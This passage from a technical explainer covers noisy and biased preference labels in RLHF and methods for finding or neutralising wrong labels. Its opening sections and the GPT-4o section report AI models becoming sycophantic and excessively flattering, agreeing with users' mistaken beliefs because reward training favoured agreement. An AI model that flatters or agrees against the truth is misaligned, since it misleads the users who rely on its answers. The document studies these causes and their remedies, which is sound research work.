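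When a strong KL penalty lets tuning change the policy only slightly, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. As the penalty weight β falls, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose correcting answers all score 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and 5% score 3. The agreeing answers have a lower average, and tuning with β = 2 makes agreement slightly less common, but tuning with β = 1 makes it more common. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, where agreement increases if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring samples.

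The difference in average reward can be traced back to the labels. Only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer, directly compare the two kinds. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair with probability P, the Bradley–Terry margin is log(P / (1 − P)). The researchers measure bias, B, as the average of this margin over mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward whenever B is positive.

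B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few clear preferences for the truth can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but choose the correction 95% of the time in the remaining tenth. The average margin is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the correction has the higher average reward.

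When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit exactly, B must be large enough to outweigh the misfit. If the average error in the predicted probabilities is u, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the difference in average reward is at least

B − u / (δ(1 − δ)).

If the probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average error is 1 percentage point, agreeing answers are guaranteed to have the higher average reward when B is above 0.11. If raters choose the agreeing answer at the same rate in every mixed pair, a B of 0.11 means they choose it about 53% of the time.

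These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and tuning that reaches the exact optimum. The link from B to the policy also assumes weak optimisation. Limited data or long training could therefore change the outcome.

Random flips at a rate below one half would shrink the raters' bias without removing it.

Shapira and colleagues tested part of this argument on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N increased, best-of-N outputs became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

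This supports the link between rewards and outputs, but it doesn't show that biased raters caused the higher scores, because the researchers didn't measure the preferences behind the reward models. Other evidence does point to raters as a source of bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of HH-RLHF by Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

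Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. In the second case, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias toward agreement to be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. They haven't tested this, but a developer could by having the prompt's author and an independent rater judge the same pairs of answers.

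### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after it became excessively flattering. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, OpenAI attributed the problem that year to too much weight on short-term preference signals during post-training. This explanation came after the fact rather than from a controlled experiment, so it can't establish how much of the flattery came from those signals.

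The explanation doesn't require any flipped labels. A user may enjoy a flattering answer at first and later regret relying on it. The record of that first reaction is accurate, so checking for recording errors would find nothing to correct, and collecting more such reactions would only reinforce the preference. Developers would have to measure something else, such as whether the advice proved useful, or give these first reactions less weight. A flipped label is easier to fix because restoring the annotator's original choice removes the error.

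## How can wrong labels be found or made harmless?

Developers can limit the damage from random label errors by collecting more labels for each pair, correcting the loss function or removing suspect pairs. Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of HH-RLHF's labels and trained two reward models, each on pairs selected by the other. The better of the two scored 76.2% on RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for an ordinary reward model. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer are much harder to remove, because most of these methods assume that the dominant pattern in the labels is correct.

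### Checking a dataset for flips

The simplest check is to have a trusted person relabel a random sample of pairs and count the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues suggest relabelling 5% of the dataset, using either human experts or a stronger language model. If 10% of the original labels are wrong and the new labels are all correct, a sample of 1,000 pairs gives the error rate to within about 1 percentage point.

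An audit works less well when few labels are wrong. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the auditor errs on 5% of pairs, the auditor will disagree with 5.9% of the labels and be wrong in 84% of those disagreements.

Wu looked for signs of flips in the trained reward models instead. The comparison of five models trained with flips and five trained without them detected flips even at the 10% rate. Wu also tried a test that needs only one model of each kind. It compares the two models on the same test pairs and counts only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these.

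With 10% of labels flipped, the test that needs fewer resources found a difference in 16 of 25 comparisons (64%). With 20% or more flipped, it found one every time. The 64% rate is about what a 0.9-point loss of accuracy would produce. On Wu's 8,552 test pairs, that loss gives roughly 520 wins to 445, an imbalance only slightly larger than the test needs to detect a difference. With 1% flipped, the test would rarely detect one. Ordinary variation between training runs may also account for some of the detections.

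Both tests require reward models trained on labels without the added flips. A developer who still has those labels could compare them with the suspect ones and find every change without training anything. The tests are more useful if the developer has kept only the old reward model, but even then they can't identify which pairs are wrong.

### What a high loss can reveal

Most methods for finding individual errors start from the loss on each pair, which depends only on the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. If that probability is 0.3, the loss is 1.20, whether or not the label is correct. A flipped label can therefore have the same loss as a correct label on a difficult pair that the reward model misjudged, such as one in which the more fluent answer contains a subtle mistake.

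The flip rate helps to tell which explanation is more likely. Suppose the reward model's probabilities are well calibrated and it gives the recorded choice a probability q of being right. The chance that the label is flipped is then

ε(1 − q) / (ε(1 − q) + (1 − ε)q).

If 10% of labels are flipped and the reward model gives a recorded label a probability of q = 0.3, the chance that the label is wrong is only 21%. A label is more likely to be wrong than right only if q is below the flip rate, which means a loss above 2.3 with 10% flips and above 4.6 with 1% flips. A label with q = 0.1 has a 50% chance of being wrong with 10% flips but an 8% chance with 1% flips, so individual wrong labels are harder to find in a cleaner dataset.

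The loss is also less informative once the reward model has memorised a pair's wrong label, because the loss then falls. It is better to measure the loss early in training or with a reward model that has not trained on the pair.

### Asking more annotators

If three annotators label each pair and each errs independently 20% of the time, their majority is wrong when all three err or exactly two do. The probability is

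0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 10.4%.

With five annotators, the majority label's error rate falls to 5.8%. Developers can get the three-annotator result more cheaply by asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree. This happens on 32% of pairs, so the average is 2.32 labels per pair instead of three.

These calculations assume that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose that on a third of the pairs, one answer is longer but wrong, and every annotator has a 60% chance of choosing it. On the other pairs, nobody makes mistakes. A single annotator is still wrong on 20% of the dataset, but adding annotators now raises the error rate.

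| Source of the errors | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 20% errors on every pair | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 60% errors on a third of the pairs | 20% | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Annotators tend to choose the wrong answer on those pairs, so a majority vote tends to be wrong too. Wu makes a similar argument about preferences that depend on how the task is presented. Everyone who sees the same page is exposed to the same influence, so combining their answers doesn't remove it. Wu proposes asking annotators how confident they are, checking their choices for consistency, or having them state their criteria before they choose, but doesn't test these ideas.

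Even when errors are independent, repeated labelling may not be the best use of a training budget. With 20% errors, 30,000 pairs labelled once carry about as much information on near ties as 10,800 clean pairs. If the developer instead labels 10,000 pairs three times each and keeps the majority label, they carry only about as much as 6,300 clean pairs. Repeated labelling makes more sense for test sets, where wrong labels distort the measured accuracy, and for prompts that are too rare or important to leave to one annotator.

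### Correcting the loss

Developers can also keep every label and change how the reward model learns from it. Write L(chosen, rejected) for the ordinary loss and L(rejected, chosen) for the loss with the label reversed. Label smoothing mixes the two:

(1 − α) L(chosen, rejected) + α L(rejected, chosen).

With α = 0.1, the reward model trains as if each label had a 10% chance of being wrong. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the model assigns the labelled preference a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a reward margin of 2.20. Training pushes larger margins back down, so the model can't lower its loss by memorising a flipped label with more confidence than that.

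However, label smoothing shrinks the average margin further rather than undoing the effect of flips. In the rice example with 90% agreement, randomly flipping 10% of the labels reduces the margin from 2.20 to 1.52, and smoothing with α = 0.1 then reduces it to 1.13.

The unbiased loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues use for DPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

((1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)) / (1 − 2ε).

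To see why this works, call the answer the annotator really preferred "better" and the other "worse". With probability 1 − ε, the label is intact and the numerator is (1 − ε) L(better, worse) − ε L(worse, better). With probability ε, the label is flipped and the two losses swap places. In the average, the coefficient of L(worse, better) is −ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε) = 0. The coefficient of L(better, worse) is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator. The average is therefore the loss that clean labels would give.

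In the rice example, with a margin of 2 and 10% flips, the unbiased loss is −0.12 for an intact label and 2.38 for a flipped one. The weighted average is 0.9 × (−0.12) + 0.1 × 2.38 = 0.13, which equals the ordinary loss on the correct label.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. It widens the gap between the losses for an intact and a flipped label, here from 2 to 2.5. With a flip rate of ε, it multiplies the gap by 1 / (1 − 2ε), so the variance that flips cause grows by the square of that factor. This variance is 1.56 times as large with 10% flips, 2.78 times with 20% and 25 times with 40%.

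The unbiased loss can also encourage memorisation. As the margin on a single pair grows in the recorded direction, the ordinary loss approaches zero, but the unbiased loss becomes negative and keeps falling without limit. A flexible reward model trained for many passes can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the margin on every recorded choice, including the flipped ones. The guarantee of unbiasedness applies to the average over many labels, and most preference pairs have only one.

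Both corrections need a value for the flip rate. The table shows the margin each would give the rice pair if the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes a different rate.

| Assumed flip rate | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| 10% | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| 15% | 0.96 | 3.11 |
| 20% | 0.81 | no limit |

If the developer underestimates the flip rate, the unbiased loss still recovers part of the lost margin. Overestimating it is more dangerous. Only 18% of the recorded labels favour "three weeks", so if the developer assumes that 20% are flips, the correction subtracts more weight than those labels have, and the margin grows without limit.

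Using a single flip rate causes similar trouble when some pairs are mislabeled more often than others. In the earlier example, one pair in six had a flip rate of 60% and the rest had none. If the developer uses the average of 10%, the clean pairs with 90% agreement get unlimited margins, and the margins of the error-prone pairs move further in the wrong direction, from −0.32 to −0.41. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested traditional methods for noisy labels on HH-RLHF in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* and judged them poorly suited to preference data for this reason.

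### Voting by ten reward models

Wang and colleagues tried to identify which of HH-RLHF's own labels were wrong. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and averaged each pair's margin across the models, which they call the pair's preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models gave the rejected answer a higher score on average, even after training on the label.

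To check whether low strength indicates a wrong label, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation set. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels on the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% on pairs with a strength near zero, and only 16.4% on the 500 weakest. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, but random ones would pull all three figures towards 50%, so they can't have created this pattern.

The researchers then trained separate reward models on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and improved when the researchers reversed the labels. Models trained on the next two tenths scored about 50%, so those pairs seem to have contained little usable information in either direction.

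A simple calculation shows when to remove a label and when to reverse it. For near ties, the information in a set of labels is roughly (right labels − wrong labels)² / total labels. If ε is the share of labels that are wrong, discarding a pair increases this information when the chance that its label is wrong exceeds about ¼ + ε/2. Reversing the label is better than discarding the pair only when that chance exceeds about ¾ − ε/2. With 10% of labels flipped, it is best to keep pairs whose chance of being wrong is below 30%, discard those from 30% to 70%, and reverse those above 70%. By GPT-4's standard, the 500 weakest pairs would be worth reversing and those with strength near zero worth discarding.

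Wang and colleagues combined their corrections with a margin term in the loss, which pushes scores further apart on pairs with higher preference strength. They then ran PPO without a KL penalty. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point rose sharply and erratically late in training with an ordinary reward model, but grew steadily with the corrected ones. In comparisons judged by GPT-4-turbo, the policies trained with the corrected reward models won clearly on harmful prompts and less clearly on ordinary requests.

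Their results also show that it is risky to choose a correction by its test accuracy. Reward models trained without label correction scored higher on the original validation labels than models trained with it. But the uncorrected models' performance was less stable on the labels from GPT-4, so they had probably learned errors that the original validation labels share.

The ten reward models can't correct a mistake they all share. They learned from the same labels and differed only in the order of the training data. If those labels favour longer answers, all ten may score a short, correct answer too low, and reversing the label on that comparison would make a correct label wrong.

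### Sending suspect pairs to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used reward margins in *RLTHF* to decide which labels people should check. They had GPT-4o label HH-RLHF's pairs, then trained a reward model on its choices. Pairs with large positive margins were probably labelled correctly. They automatically reversed the labels with the most negative margins and sent the next group to human annotators. In the next round of training, they left out many doubtful pairs and repeated the human-checked pairs several times so that the rest of the data didn't outweigh them.

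After several rounds, preference accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels on only 6% of the dataset. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs gave about a sixteenth of the improvement. The 89.6% isn't comparable with other HH-RLHF results. Other reward models usually score around 70% on the dataset's own test labels, so this experiment probably used cleaner labels or easier pairs.

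In a control test without any human labels, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The reward model had learned GPT-4o's mistakes as if they were rules, so its margins couldn't be used to find them. Reversing labels may have helped Wang and colleagues because HH-RLHF's errors came from many different crowdworkers and were probably less uniform than those of one language model.

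Human labels alone weren't enough either. When Xu and colleagues kept the human checks but didn't repeat the checked pairs or leave out the doubtful pairs, accuracy after five rounds was 75.8%. A few corrected labels have little influence if many similar pairs still have the original mistake.

The full method also produced better outputs. A policy tuned with DPO on the corrected labels won 58.1% of comparisons with the model before preference tuning, compared with 49.2% using GPT-4o's labels alone and 55.7% using human labels on every pair. The researchers attribute the lead over full human labelling to the removal of doubtful pairs, since the human labels also contained errors.

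### Two reward models that choose for each other

A reward model that filters its own training data tends to keep the labels that agree with its existing mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by training two 3-billion-parameter Llama models together. For every batch, each model picks the pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those. They set the share of pairs to discard in advance, at 20% when either none or 20% of the labels are flipped, and at 30% when 40% are flipped. They also use a curriculum, sorting the data before each pass so that pairs with large margins come first.

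The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models trained on HH-RLHF. ROPO, a method from Liang and colleagues, reduces the influence of labels that look wrong.

| Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Label smoothing | 69.8% | 69.3% | 57.2% |
| Unbiased loss | 74.0% | 69.2% | 62.8% |
| ROPO | 72.5% | 72.9% | 51.3% |
| One model filters for itself | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
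| Curriculum, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models, no curriculum | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models and curriculum | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

The three rival corrections beat the ordinary loss with 20% of labels flipped but did worse than it with 40% flipped. HH-RLHF already contained errors, so the total share of wrong labels may have been close to 45%. At such rates, the unbiased loss becomes extremely noisy, and label smoothing shrinks the few differences that remain. On Skywork-Reward, however, label smoothing and ROPO still beat the ordinary loss with 40% flipped.

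The combined method's lead of about 10 points can't all come from removing the added flips, because it was slightly larger when no flips were added. The lead may partly reflect errors already in HH-RLHF, but the curriculum alone gained about 7 points at every flip rate without discarding any pairs. Adding the two-model filter gained another 3 to 4 points. On HH-RLHF's own test pairs, at a 40% flip rate, the combined method scored 61.1% and the ordinary loss 60.0%, a much smaller difference than on RewardBench.

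In the comparison of policies, the method looks more like a remedy for noise. Zhang and colleagues applied it to DPO and compared the resulting policies with those from ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Counting ties as half a win, their policies won 53% of comparisons without added flips, 58.5% with 20% and 68.5% with 40%.

They also tested filtering on the errors already in HH-RLHF. On helpfulness prompts, a policy tuned with a reward model trained on the half of the pairs with low, stable losses had a win rate of 59.6%, compared with 53.5% when the reward model was trained on the full dataset. On harmlessness prompts, the win rates were 73.3% and 59.8%. Discarding half the data can therefore improve the outputs, although some of the discarded pairs were probably correct but difficult.

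Training two models takes about 2.6 times as much computation as training one. Two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models scored 77.2% on RewardBench, while a single 7-billion-parameter model requiring similar computation scored 73.0%. Averaging two separately trained Llama models gave only 68.8%, so the benefit comes from exchanging training pairs.

### Reward models designed for noisy labels

Duan and colleagues changed the reward model itself. Their model describes each answer by many non-negative factors and scores it by their weighted sum. It learns a range of plausible values for each factor, and a penalty keeps most factors near zero. This should make it harder for the model to fit a rare error or rely on an incidental feature.

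Duan and colleagues tested their method on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 preference pairs, with 10 to 40% of the labels flipped. With 40% flipped, their model performed about as well as an ordinary reward model trained with 10 to 20% flipped. Without added flips, it scored 72.5% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary model. Label smoothing lowered the ordinary model's accuracy to 61.1%, and an ensemble, which combines several separately trained reward models, reached 65.2%. The regularised reward model of Yang and colleagues, which is also trained to generate text while it learns to score answers, reached 66.8%. With ten times as much data, the lead of Duan and colleagues' model over the ordinary one fell from 8 points to 5.

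The design also reduced reliance on length. On test pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But if annotators had consistently preferred longer answers, length would have helped predict their labels, and the penalty might not have removed the reliance on it.

Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. They match recorded labels to predicted scores. The mismatch is larger if the answers differ in meaning or the label conflicts with the score. The method has to match only a chosen share of the labels, so it can leave out a label that conflicts with the scores of similar answers. The best share to keep was about one minus the flip rate.

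When labels were flipped, the method's mean squared error was lower than ordinary training's by 24% on HelpSteer and 36% on PKU-SafeRLHF. But Pan and colleagues created the labels by dividing ratings of single answers into high and low, so the results may not carry over to preference pairs. They also acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern, because a wrong label then matches its neighbours.

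In Gao and colleagues' DPO experiments, regularising the model with more dropout or a stronger KL penalty did not reduce the damage from noise. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. Neither technique adds information about which labels are right.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what the developer has to know before using them.

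| Method | Needed in advance | Main cost | Errors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing trained models | A reward model trained on trusted labels | Up to ten training runs | Added flips |
| Majority vote | Annotators whose errors are independent | 2.3 to 5 labels per pair | Calculation only |
| Label smoothing | A rough flip rate | Almost none | Original errors and added flips |
| Unbiased loss | An accurate flip rate that applies to every pair | Noisier training | Original errors and added flips |
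| Voting by ten reward models | A cut-off for suspect pairs | Ten extra training runs | Original errors |
| Targeted human checks | People to label 6 to 7% of the pairs | Several rounds of training | GPT-4o's errors |
| Two reward models | The share of pairs to discard | 2.6 times the training computation | Original errors and added flips |
| Non-negative factors | The strength of the penalty | A small addition to the model | Original errors and added flips |
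| Optimal transport | The share of labels to keep | Matching labels during training | Added flips |

Filtering is a reasonable choice for a dataset such as HH-RLHF. Suppose 100 pairs include 25 with wrong labels, and a filter discards 20 pairs, 12 of them mislabeled. By the rough formula above, the information in the dataset rises from the equivalent of 25 clean pairs to about 36.

The same filter would harm a dataset with only 1% wrong labels. Even if it caught every error, 19 of the 20 pairs it discarded would be correct, and the information would fall from the equivalent of 96 clean pairs to 80. The share to discard should therefore be close to the flip rate, and at 1% discarding any pairs would help little. A small audit would be a better first step, because it can show whether the errors are scattered or come from a single fault that the developer can correct.
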